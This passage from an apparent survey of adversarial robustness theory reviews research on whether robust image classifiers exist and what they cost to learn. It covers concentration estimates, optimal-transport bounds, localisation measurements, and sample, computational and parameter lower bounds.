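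This is less surprising than it sounds, because the images that a person would label "cat" include every recognisable cat under every pattern of noise. In the vast majority of these images, the cat is probably barely visible, and a small change can make it disappear. Clear photographs are a negligible share of these images, so a classifier, human or artificial, could be robust on every clear photograph without contradicting the theorem.

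## Do real images meet the premises of the impossibility theorems?

The theorems in the previous section apply to photographs only if photographs meet their premises. Since 2019, several groups have tested such premises on real images.

### Estimating concentration from a sample

If measure concentrates, almost every input lies close to any error region of noticeable size. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this into a quantity that one can estimate from images. Let $\mu(\mathcal{E})$ be the probability of an error region and $\mathcal{E}_\varepsilon$ the set of all inputs within ε of it. The researchers looked for the error region that grows least when expanded by ε:

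$$h(\alpha,\varepsilon)=\min\{\,\mu(\mathcal{E}_\varepsilon)\;:\;\mu(\mathcal{E})\ge\alpha\,\}.$$

Under the error-region definition, an attacker with a budget of ε succeeds on exactly the inputs in $\mathcal{E}_\varepsilon$. A classifier with an error rate of at least α therefore has a robust accuracy of at most $1-h(\alpha,\varepsilon)$. This bound is the intrinsic robustness of the set of all such classifiers. It does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors. Mahloujifar's group set α near the error rates of good networks, at 1 percent for MNIST and 5 percent for CIFAR-10.

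Nobody can search every possible region, so they searched simple shapes. For l2 changes, they built the error region from balls. For l-infinity changes, they covered the dense parts of the data with boxes and put the errors outside:

1. Rank the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, so that images in dense areas come first.
2. Take the densest share of the images, sort them into $T$ clusters, and enclose each cluster in a box.
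3. Enlarge every box by ε on all sides. Everything outside the enlarged boxes is the error region.
4. Count the images outside the enlarged boxes, which gives the clean error, and those outside the original boxes, which gives the error under attack. An image inside an original box is safe because a change of ε cannot take it out of the enlarged one.
5. Adjust the share in step 2 until the clean error is just above α.

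They proved that the estimate converges to the true value as the number of boxes $T$ grows, provided the sample has at least $T^4$ images. The best setting for CIFAR-10 used 40 boxes, which requires 2.56 million images, but the training set has only 50,000. However, the results below come from separate test images, which limits the error from boxes that fit only the training set.

Apart from sampling error, a better search can only find an error region that grows less. Some rule therefore reaches each estimated limit, and the true limits may be higher. That rule is wrong inside the error region and correct everywhere else, and it may be infeasible to learn. The table compares the estimates with the robust accuracy of trained models of the time.

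| Dataset and budget | Clean error, trained model | Robust accuracy, trained model | Clean error, region found | Estimated limit on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-infinity 0.3 | 1.2% | 89.3% | 1.35% | 91.7% |
| MNIST, l2 1.5 | 1.0% | 80.0% | 1.08% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 12.7% | 47.0% | 14.2% | 70.8% |

On MNIST with l-infinity changes, the trained network was within 2.4 points of the estimate. On CIFAR-10 it was 24 points short, a gap that concentration cannot explain. The estimate also depends strongly on the classifier's error rate, and it rose to 81.9 percent when the share of mislabeled CIFAR-10 images was 5.9 percent rather than 14.2 percent. The search also found a region covering 5.14 percent of the images that l2 changes of up to 0.49 expanded to only 5.83 percent.

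### Half-spaces

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes and balls with half-spaces. The distance formula for linear models gives the exact distance from any image to a half-space, and the estimate settles with about a tenth as many images. Their choice of shape comes from a theorem about normal distributions. If the data is normal with covariance matrix Σ, then in the l2 norm and in the l-infinity norm

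$$\mu(\mathcal{E}_\varepsilon)\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu(\mathcal{E}))+\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\Sigma^{1/2}\|}\right),$$

with the matrix norm that matches the way of measuring changes. In the l2 case, $\|\Sigma^{1/2}\|$ is the standard deviation along the direction in which the data varies most, and a half-space facing that direction grows least. Take an error rate of 5 percent and a budget of 1. If the standard deviation is 1 in every direction, the expanded region covers at least 26 percent of the inputs. If it is 10 in a single direction, some error region grows only to 6.1 percent.

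Photographs are stretched in this way, partly because they differ a lot in overall brightness. Suppose each photograph's average brightness is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.12, and a classifier mislabels exactly the darkest 5 percent of photographs. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker lower a photograph's average brightness by 0.031, about a quarter of a standard deviation. That brings only another 3.3 percent of photographs into the error region, even though the attacker can change thousands of coordinates.

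For CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, using half-spaces raised the estimated limit on robustness from about 82 percent to above 93 percent. Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration is not the main cause of adversarial examples on the image sets they tested.

### Errors on ambiguous images

Training is unlikely to produce a classifier that fails only on dark photographs. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that the search for the error region that grows least ignores labels, so reassigning every label at random would not change the limit. In their example of two normal clusters, one for each class, that region lies on the side of a cluster farthest from the other class, where any sensible classifier would be right.

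They therefore restricted the search to regions where people find the images hard to label. The data came from CIFAR-10H, a collection of labels that many people gave to the CIFAR-10 test images. If $\eta_y$ is the share of people who chose label $y$, and $c$ is the official label, the uncertainty of an image is

$$1-\eta_c+\max_{y\neq c}\eta_y.$$

An image that 90 percent of people call a cat and 10 percent call a dog has an uncertainty of 0.2 if its official label is "cat". An even split gives 1, and an official label that everyone rejects gives 2. More than 80 percent of the test images score below 0.1. The images that leading robust networks misclassified had average uncertainties between 0.17 and 0.23, so Zhang and Evans required the error region to have an average uncertainty of at least 0.17.

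For classifiers with a clean error of about 8 percent, accounting for the tendency of errors to fall on ambiguous images lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy at 8/255 from 90 to 82 percent. Clean errors alone would leave at most 92 percent, so by these estimates concentration lowers the limit by 2 points and this tendency lowers it by another 8. The best network of the time had a robust accuracy of 66 percent, and the remaining gap of 16 points has some other cause. The 8 points may be an overestimate, because Zhang and Evans searched with unions of hypercubes, and a better search could raise the 82 percent.

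Ambiguous images directly account for little of the robustness problem. Zhang and Evans let one robust network decline to answer on the 2 percent of images with the highest uncertainty. Its clean accuracy rose from 89.7 to 90.3 percent, and its robust accuracy rose from 59.5 to 60.4 percent.

### Optimal transport between classes

Because the concentration estimate uses no labels, it also does not account for overlaps between classes, even at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every MNIST digit into the same grey image. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal derived a limit that does account for them in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019). Their limit uses the corrupted-instance definition and applies to every classifier, whatever its error rate.

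Suppose a sample contains 100 cat images and 100 dog images, and we link a cat to a dog whenever some altered image lies within the attacker's budget of both. Any label for that altered image is wrong for one of the two, so every classifier misclassifies at least one image from each linked pair under attack. If we can pick 10 linked pairs without using any image twice, every classifier misclassifies at least 10 of the 200 images under attack, or 5 percent. If 10 is the largest possible number of such pairs, some classifier misclassifies exactly 10. Adversarial pruning solves the same graph problem for nearest neighbours, with r equal to the attacker's budget.

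For any two equally common classes, the theorem gives the lowest possible error under attack as

$$\frac{1-C}{2},$$

where $C$ is the optimal transport cost, the smallest share of one class that remains unpaired when one pairs it with the other class as fully as the budget allows. In the example $C$ is 0.9, which gives 5 percent again.

Bhagoji and colleagues found the lowest possible error under attack for two normal distributions with the same covariance and opposite means, and showed that a linear classifier achieves it. In one example, every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1. One coordinate has a mean of 2 in one class and −2 in the other, and 900 more have means of 0.1 and −0.1. The best classifier for unaltered inputs uses all 901 coordinates and errs on 0.016 percent of them. An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.1 can cancel the difference between the class means in each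 of the 900 weak coordinates and raise this classifier's error to 14.6 percent. A classifier that uses only the strong coordinate errs on 2.9 percent of inputs under attack, which is the lowest possible, but also on 2.3 percent of unaltered inputs. The data distribution therefore forces a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy in this example.

The group then computed the bound for pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST and compared it with the error of robustly trained networks. The gap grew as larger changes to the images were allowed, most of all on CIFAR-10. For l-infinity changes, Prescott and colleagues describe the bound as close to zero, so the overlap between classes in these samples rules out almost no level of robust accuracy.

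### The distance between classes

The bound is zero when no two images with different labels lie within twice the budget of each other. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that this holds in four image datasets, where images of different classes are at least 2r apart in pixel space and r is well above the usual budgets. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) puts r at about three to seven times the budgets common in robustness studies.

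If whole classes are this far apart, a rule that gives each input the label of the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust, as explained in the section on nearest neighbours. The 2020 paper also constructs networks that are both accurate and robust on at least some of the four datasets, so a network can come close to such a rule on those datasets.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The l-infinity distance between two photographs is the difference at the pixel where they differ most, and almost any two photographs differ a lot at some pixel. Even if someone assigned the labels at random, images with different labels would be far apart unless the collection contained near-duplicates. Separation in a sample therefore proves that a classifier can memorise those images robustly, but not that the classes stay apart outside the sample, and a larger sample could contain closer pairs.

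### A robust classifier requires localised data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what a data distribution must look like for a robust classifier to exist. They scale the inputs to fit in an $n$-dimensional ball of radius 1 and measure changes in the l2 norm. If a classifier errs on at most a share δ of inputs under attacks of size ε, then at least one class has $1-\delta$ of its probability in a set with a volume of at most

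$$V e^{-n\varepsilon},$$

where $V$ is the volume of the region to which the classifier gives that label. In other words, the class is localised. (Pal and colleagues say "concentrated".) If there are $K$ equally common classes, all of them are localised, with $K\delta$ in place of δ.

For the proof, let $A$ be the region that the classifier labels "cat". Its core, $A^{-\varepsilon}$, consists of the points from which no change of size ε leads out of $A$. A cat outside the core is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example, so if the classifier is robust on cats, nearly all cats are in the core. Adding a layer of thickness ε around the core gives a set that still lies inside $A$. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result about the volumes of such enlarged sets, then gives

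$$\mathrm{Vol}(A)^{1/n}\;\ge\;\mathrm{Vol}(A^{-\varepsilon})^{1/n}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Vol}(B)^{1/n},$$

where $B$ is the whole ball. Since $B$ contains $A$, one can replace $\mathrm{Vol}(B)$ with $\mathrm{Vol}(A)$ and rearrange to get

$$\mathrm{Vol}(A^{-\varepsilon})\le(1-\varepsilon)^n\,\mathrm{Vol}(A)\le e^{-n\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{Vol}(A).$$

With the 3,072 coordinates of CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.01, the core takes up less than one part in 20 trillion of the region.

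Localisation alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small set. It is also easy to achieve in high dimensions, where any data that stays at least 1 percent of the radius away from the edge of the ball fits into a tiny fraction of the ball's volume, whatever its labels.

The second theorem also assumes that the classes are mostly separated. Let $S_k$ be a set that contains at least $1-\delta$ of class $k$, and suppose that at most a share γ of each class lies within 2ε of another class's set. Then some classifier has a robust accuracy of at least $1-\delta-\gamma$. It gives label $k$ to every point within ε of $S_k$ and farther than ε from all the other sets. If an input from class $k$ lies in $S_k$ and is more than 2ε from the other sets, a change of at most ε leaves it within ε of $S_k$ and more than ε from the others, so the classifier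 still labels it correctly. If δ is 1 percent and γ is 2 percent, the robust accuracy is at least 97 percent. The proof relies on the separation between the sets and doesn't use their volume.

Pal and colleagues also constructed a case where the bound of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing. On a high-dimensional sphere, the points of one class have distances from a fixed point $P$ spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The other class covers the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary between them classifies everything correctly. An attacker with a budget of 0.01 can move a tenth of the first class across the boundary, but almost none of the second, because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere is far from any one point. If the two classes are equally common, robust accuracy is about 95 percent. The bound gives no guarantee because the density of the first class grows without limit near $P$.

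The example does not contradict the impossibility theorems, which assume less localised data. Pal and colleagues suggest that natural images may be localised, because people recognise them robustly.

### Localisation and attacks as resolution grows

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localisation directly. They used three collections: photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed (VegSeed), photographs of 30 dishes (Food-30), and images that the classifier has to match to one of ten image generators (ResynthDB). Earlier studies had enlarged small images or compared datasets with different content. This group shrank the same large images to several sizes, so the number of coordinates changed while the content stayed the same.

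For each class, they drew the smallest box around its images, with sides along the directions in which the images vary most and least. If the box has volume $V$ in $n$ dimensions, their measure is

$$\lambda=-\frac{\ln V}{n}.$$

The geometric mean of the box's sides is then $e^{-\lambda}$, so a λ of 0.80 means a typical side of 0.45, and a λ of 2.91 means a typical side of 0.05. The table gives λ for images of 32 × 32 and 96 × 96 pixels.

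| Image set | Average class, 32 | Average class, 96 | Whole set, 32 | Whole set, 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

These values make Shafahi's bound uninformative. A class in a box of volume $e^{-\lambda n}$ has a density of at least $e^{\lambda n}$ somewhere, so the bound gives a guarantee only if the mean squared change per coordinate is above roughly λ/π. For the lowest average λ in the table, 0.80, this threshold is about 0.25, which is enough to turn any image grey. In most cases, the attacks in the study needed a mean squared change of about 0.0001 or less.

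The researchers then trained 192 networks, one for each combination of four designs, four treatments (ordinary training, adversarial training, compressing the input as a JPEG and removing noise from the input), four resolutions and the three image sets. They attacked every network with gradient steps and recorded the mean squared change that was enough to fool it on 90 percent of the images it had classified correctly. The table shows this change, in millionths, for the most robust of the 16 networks at each resolution on each image set, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

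| Image set | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 |
| Food-30 | 315 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.6 |
| ResynthDB | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.5 | 3.3 |

On seeds, the typical change to a colour value fell from about 6.6 to 1.7 of the 255 grey levels. Adversarial training gave the most robust network in every case except ResynthDB at the highest resolution. The study also extended Shafahi's theorem to attacks that aim for a particular wrong label. On average, these attacks needed two to four times the mean squared change of attacks that accept any wrong label. The extended theorem relies on the same limit on density, so it is no better at explaining attacks on these images.

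The networks became less robust relative to the length of the image, but not in absolute terms. A 400 × 400 image has 39 times as many coordinates as a 64 × 64 one, so the total l2 length of the adversarial change rose from 2.9 to 4.6 on seeds and from 2.0 to 5.2 on food. The length of the image itself grew more, about sixfold.

Higher resolution cannot by itself lower the best robust accuracy at a fixed mean squared change. A classifier can shrink a 256 × 256 photograph to 64 × 64 by averaging each block of 4 × 4 pixels, then pass the result to a network for images of that size. Averaging cannot increase the mean squared size of the attacker's change, so this classifier is at least as robust as the small network. On seeds, the most robust small network withstood about nine times the mean squared change that the most robust 256 × 256 network did. The networks for small images were usually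 less accurate on unaltered images, but the loss of robustness at higher resolution comes from how networks use the finer detail and is not a limit on every classifier.

The estimate of localisation has several weaknesses. A box has zero volume if there are fewer images than dimensions, so the researchers made at least 30,000 images per class by rotating, cropping and filtering the originals (only 300 per class in VegSeed). They describe the enlarged set as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class. Images at 96 × 96 pixels have 27,648 coordinates, almost as many as there are images. With so few images per coordinate, the sample understates how much the class varies in its least variable directions, which inflates λ most at the highest resolution.

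A small box is also poor evidence that classes are separate, because the whole image sets are nearly as localised as their individual classes. This is probably because neighbouring pixels resemble each other in any photograph, especially at high resolution. In an extreme case, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged images of digits by repeating pixels. The enlarged images lie in a set of zero volume, but the best possible robustness is unchanged relative to the length of the image vector. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not test whether classes are separate, and they consider such a test generally intractable for real images.

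All 192 classifiers in the study were neural networks. Training a forest or a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same images might show whether other families lose robustness in the same way.

Measurements of standard image sets have found no property of the data that rules out a robust classifier at common perturbation budgets. They did not test whether photographs come from a smooth generator, although the bound on robustness computed from that premise was far above what networks achieve. The evidence that a robust classifier exists comes from the distances between sampled images and from human vision, and neither proves that one exists for all photographs at a given budget. Even if one exists, learning it may take more data or computation than anyone can supply.

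## When a robust classifier exists but is costly to learn

Learning a robust classifier can take more training examples, more computation or a larger model than learning one that is merely accurate. Researchers have proved theorems about each of these requirements, and the theorems differ in which learners they cover.

### Number of examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed a task with two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input has $d$ coordinates and comes from a normal distribution with mean $y\theta$ and standard deviation σ in every direction. The vector θ is unknown to the learner and has length $\sqrt{d}$, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The noise σ is of order $d^{1/4}$, so in high dimensions any single coordinate is weak evidence of the class.

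One labelled example is still enough for accurate classification. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights $w$ of a linear classifier. Suppose $d$ is 10,000, σ is 5 and every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1. On new positive inputs, the score $w \cdot x$ averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so fewer than 1 in 10,000 are misclassified.

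An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.25 can lower the score by $0.25\,\|w\|_1$. The weights are mostly noise from the single example and have an average size of about 4.1, so the score can fall by about 10,200, and robust accuracy is just under 50 percent. Using θ itself as the weights gives a robust classifier, whose score has a standard deviation of only 500 and can be lowered by only 2,500. Averaging several examples brings the weights closer to θ and raises robust accuracy to about 93 percent with two examples and over 99.9 percent with four.

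The same calculation shows how the number grows. An average of $n$ examples leaves noise of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ in each weight. While this noise dominates, the attacker can lower the score by about $0.8\,\varepsilon d \sigma/\sqrt{n}$. That has to stay below the average score, $d$, which requires

$$n > 0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2.$$

Since σ² grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, a task with 100 times as many coordinates takes ten times as many examples to learn robustly, but ordinary learning still takes only one example.

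Schmidt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better. Suppose θ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. After $n$ examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is some vector $\bar z$. Given only those examples, a new positive input is normally distributed around $\bar z$ and a new negative one around $-\bar z$, with the same spread. The attacker subtracts $\bar z$ from positive inputs and adds it to negative ones. Both classes then have the same distribution around zero, and no classifier can do better than a coin toss. The attack stays within the budget if no coordinate of $\bar z$ is larger than ε, which is likely as long as $n$ is below roughly

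$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}.$$

This lower bound applies to every learner, regardless of its model family or how much computation it uses. The attack depends only on the training data, so the same perturbation works against any classifier trained on that data, which may be another reason attacks transfer between models. But because of the logarithm and constants in the bound, with σ equal to half of $d^{1/4}$, as in the example, and a budget of 0.25, the proof rules out robust learning from a single example only once $d$ reaches about three million.

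The gap also depends on the data. In a second task, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with a fixed pattern for its class slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for ordinary learning, but a linear classifier needs about $\sqrt{d}$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to become robust even to small changes. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes every change smaller than 1, so it learns robustly from one example. MNIST resembles this task because its pixels are nearly black and white. Adding a rounding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of MNIST training images it needed for robustness, but a similar layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

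On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network fitted the whole training set even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47 percent. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 images, clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. Their experiments support this for the networks they trained, but do not show that every learner would need more images.

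The extra examples may not need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into a part that measures accuracy and a part that measures whether predictions stay the same when inputs change slightly. Only the first part requires labels. In the task with two normal distributions, unlabelled inputs vary most along the direction of θ, so enough of them reveal θ except for its sign, which a few labels can determine. Zhai and colleagues also used unlabelled images to improve robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

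### Learners that may answer outside the class

Schmidt's result concerns one kind of data. Learning theory also covers which classes of classifiers can be learned on any data. For ordinary learning, this depends on the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers on inputs with $d$ coordinates have VC dimension $d+1$. If a class has finite VC dimension, a learner with enough examples can learn it by picking a member that makes the fewest training errors.

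*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) showed that robust learning can fail if the learner must choose a classifier from the given class. The proof uses $3m$ inputs so far apart that an attacker can never move two of them to the same point. Each classifier in the class answers "no" at one point near each of $m$ of these inputs, and "yes" everywhere else. No two classifiers answer "no" at the same point, which keeps the VC dimension at 1 or below. The data come from $2m$ of the inputs, all labelled "yes", and one classifier in the class answers "yes" everywhere near them.

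A learner with $m$ examples can choose a classifier with no weak points near them. But that classifier must have $m$ weak points near inputs outside the sample, and the learner cannot tell which of those inputs occur in the data. Averaged over the possible choices of data, at least a quarter of inputs lie next to a weak point. A classifier that answers "yes" everywhere would be perfectly robust, but the class doesn't contain one. Montasser and colleagues combined such classes for every $m$ into a single class with a VC dimension of at most 1. No number of examples is enough to learn this class robustly by choosing a classifier from it.

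Montasser and colleagues also proved that a learner allowed to return a classifier outside the class can robustly learn any class of finite VC dimension, against any attacker. The learner trains members of the class on small subsets of the data and returns their majority vote. It chooses the subsets so that this vote is correct on every altered version of every training input. The proof's bound on the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, though for linear classifiers it grows only with about the square of $d$. The theorem doesn't contradict the hardness result for monotone conjunctions, because that result uses the error-region definition, while the theorem compares the prediction on the altered input with the original input's label.

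The negative result applies to every learner that must return a member of the class, including ordinary adversarial training of a single network. But the class in the proof is contrived, and Montasser and colleagues did not show that neural networks of a given design form such a class.

### Computation

A small number of examples may be enough to determine a robust classifier that no one can find in a reasonable time. Suppose a learner knows that one of $2^{3072}$ candidate classifiers makes no errors under attack. A candidate that fails under attack on more than 10 percent of inputs handles $n$ random examples without error with a probability below $0.9^n$. About 20,300 examples are therefore enough to rule out all such candidates with 99 percent confidence, but checking the candidates one by one would take far longer than the age of the universe.

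Bubeck and colleagues used a more general version of this argument to show that the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. They then built a task that can be learned from a number of examples proportional to $d$ by searching through all the candidates, but any method that uses the data only through averages needs exponentially many.

The task uses pairs of distributions that are far apart but have the same averages for low powers of $x$. For example, one class takes the values 1 and −1 equally often, and the other takes 0 two thirds of the time and $\sqrt{3}$ and $-\sqrt{3}$ a sixth of the time each. Values from different classes are always at least 0.73 apart, so a classifier can tell the classes apart robustly. But the averages of $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$ are 0, 1 and 0 for both classes, as they are for a standard normal variable. The two classes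 first differ in the average of $x^4$, which is 1 for the first and 3 for the second. Distributions with more values can agree on more of these averages.

Bubeck and colleagues placed such distributions, slightly blurred, along a few hidden directions in a space of $d$ dimensions and filled the other directions with normal noise. An average reveals the difference only if the learner takes it almost exactly along the hidden directions, and there are exponentially many nearly perpendicular sets of directions to try. They also added one coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier can use this coordinate to tell the classes apart, but an attacker with a budget above ρ can erase it. The learner then has to find the hidden directions.

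*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) removes the restriction to methods that use averages. It relies on the cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and any of them can be used to build a pseudorandom function $F_k$, whose outputs look random to every efficient algorithm that lacks the secret key $k$.

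In their task, each input begins with its label, 0 or 1. The rest encodes a string $x$ and one more bit, which is $F_k(x)$ in one class and the opposite bit in the other, where $F_k$ is a pseudorandom function with secret key $k$. The encoding uses an error-correcting code, so $x$ and the extra bit can be recovered after many changes. A classifier that contains the key ignores the first bit, decodes the rest and computes $F_k(x)$ to find the label. On an input of 1,000 bits, it can withstand 125 changed bits. A learner without the key can only copy the first bit, so an attacker can fool it by changing that bit. To get the label right after this attack, the learner would have to predict the pseudorandom function.

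The result covers every learner that runs in polynomial time, including nearest neighbours and decision trees. The assumption is unproven, but most of cryptography relies on it. Degwekar and colleagues also replaced $F_k$ with a function that no efficient algorithm can compute much better than by guessing. This version needs no cryptographic assumption. A robust classifier still exists, but none runs efficiently, so the obstacle is running the classifier rather than learning it.

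Both tasks are artificial. Degwekar and colleagues also constructed a third task, which has no separate coordinate for the label. One class consists of the words of a random code, and the other consists of the same words with every bit reversed. A learner can easily distinguish the classes and even generate new examples. Once an attacker adds noise, distinguishing them is as hard as decoding a random code, a standard problem in cryptography. Degwekar and colleagues consider this task more natural, but it is still very different from classifying photographs.

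They also proved a converse. If an efficient robust classifier exists for a task, but a single efficient attack reduces every efficiently learned classifier to guessing, then one can use the task to build a one-way function. They would be surprised if photographs could be used for cryptography in this way, and they suggest that natural tasks with a robust classifier may also have an undiscovered efficient learning algorithm. The argument does not rule out less extreme difficulty, such as a natural task where efficient learners do better than guessing but never become very robust, or where different classifiers require different attacks.

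### Efficient learning for normally distributed data

An efficient algorithm for robust learning exists when the inputs have a standard normal distribution. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) considers classifiers for which the probability that an input lies within an l2 distance $r$ of the decision boundary is at most $Kr$, for every $r$. A smaller $K$ means a more robust classifier. $K$ is constant for a ball and grows like $\sqrt{\log m}$ for an intersection of $m$ half-spaces.

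Earlier algorithms could find a classifier nearly as accurate as the best one of this kind, but the result itself might not be robust. These algorithms fit a polynomial to the labels and use its sign as the prediction, and the sign of a polynomial can change at many places close to the data. The new algorithm adds a coordinate $a$ to the polynomial, so that $Q(x,a)$ estimates the highest value within a distance $a$ of $x$, and $Q(x,-a)$ the lowest. The training data contain no such distances, but a good estimate has to satisfy

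$$\|\nabla_x Q(x,a)\|_2 \le \frac{\partial Q(x,a)}{\partial a},$$

because moving $x$ by a small step cannot raise the highest value more than widening the search by the same step. The algorithm looks for a polynomial that fits the labels, nearly satisfies this condition, and has a small average gap between $Q(x,r)$ and $Q(x,-r)$. After some smoothing, the gap limits how much an attacker can change the output.

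The resulting classifier has an error within ε of the best possible for a given $K$, where ε is now the allowed excess error and not a perturbation budget. The share of inputs within $r$ of its boundary is at most a constant times $Kr$. If $Kr$ is at most about ε, the running time is

$$d^{\,\tilde O(K^2/\varepsilon^2)},$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Algorithms that use only averages need nearly this long even to learn the same class without robustness, so robustness adds almost nothing to the cost.

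The algorithm is efficient in theory but far too slow to run. With $K=1$ and an excess error of 10 percent, the exponent is about 100 before including the hidden factors. The theorem does not contradict the hardness results, because they use data that is not normally distributed. The data of Bubeck and colleagues has gaps between the classes along the hidden directions, and the cryptographic tasks use strings of bits. Photographs are not normally distributed either, so whether they permit efficient robust learning remains open.

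### Number of parameters

A learner may also need a larger model. Bubeck and Sellke proved a lower bound on its size in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, here of the model's output rather than of an image generator. The main premise is isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure. If one scales the inputs to a typical length of 1, then any function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ satisfies

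$$P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$$

for some number $c$ that does not grow with $d$. The simplest case of the proof, leaving out constants and logarithms, has $n$ training labels that are pure coin tosses, 0 or 1.

1. A function that fits every label equals 1 on about half of the training inputs and 0 on the other half.
2. The average of $f$ cannot be close to both 0 and 1. By isoperimetry, $f$ therefore takes at least one of these two values with a probability of at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$.
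3. About $n/2$ independent training inputs would all have to fall where $f$ takes this rare value. The chance that a given $f$ fits the labels is therefore about $e^{-nd/L^2}$ at most.
4. A family with $p$ parameters contains about $e^p$ functions that differ noticeably. The chance that any of them fits is at most about $e^{p-nd/L^2}$, which is tiny unless $p$ is at least $nd/L^2$.

Rearranging gives

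$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images with 3,072 coordinates each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. The table gives the smallest possible $L$ for several model sizes, again without constants. The last column gives the shortest distance over which an output with that $L$ can go from 0 to 1, as a fraction of the length of an image.

| Parameters | Smallest L | Distance from 0 to 1 |
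|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 0.018 |
| 1.54 million | 10 | 0.10 |
| 15.4 million | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 154 million | 1 | 1 |

A model with one parameter per image can fit the labels, but a smooth fit takes about 3,072 times as many.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) sets out the full theorem's three assumptions. The labels must contain some noise, and the law limits only models whose training error is below the noise level. The parameters must be bounded, and small changes to them must change the output only slightly. The input distribution must satisfy isoperimetry or be a mixture of distributions that do. The law therefore covers neural networks and other smoothly parametrised families, however they are trained, but not nearest neighbours or decision trees, whose outputs change abruptly. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*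 (2026) studies networks with unbounded weights.

Isoperimetry is doubtful for photographs, because measurements on CIFAR-10 found much less concentration than is needed by the theorems that apply to every classifier. If the average brightness of photographs has a standard deviation of 0.12, as in the earlier example, and a mean of 0.5, then a typical variation in brightness moves an image by nearly a quarter of its length. Isoperimetry with $c=1$ allows a typical variation of only about 2 percent in any direction. Accommodating the variation in brightness requires a $c$ well over 100, which divides the required number of parameters by the same factor and reduces it from 154 million to about one million. Treating photographs as a mixture of darker and brighter groups might account for some of the variation and keep the requirement higher.

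The original law concerns regression, where the output is a number. A classifier's output jumps from one label to another, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The constant of the underlying score isn't informative either, since dividing the score by 1,000 makes it smoother without changing any label. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore used the average l2 distance $S$ from an input to the decision boundary. They consider a finite set of classifiers and let $p$ be the logarithm of their number, which for a model stored with limited precision is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Suppose every classifier in the set has some error on new data, and one of them has a training error lower than the best of these by at least ε. With high probability, its average distance is then below

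$$\max\left\{\frac{3K}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{c\,p}{nd}},\;\sqrt{\frac{8c}{d}\log\frac{6K}{\varepsilon}}\right\},$$

where $K$ is an unspecified constant. The theorem also requires isoperimetry and a mild condition on the shape of the decision regions. It covers networks with quantised weights, which can take only a limited set of values, and its proof does not depend on the classifiers being neural networks.

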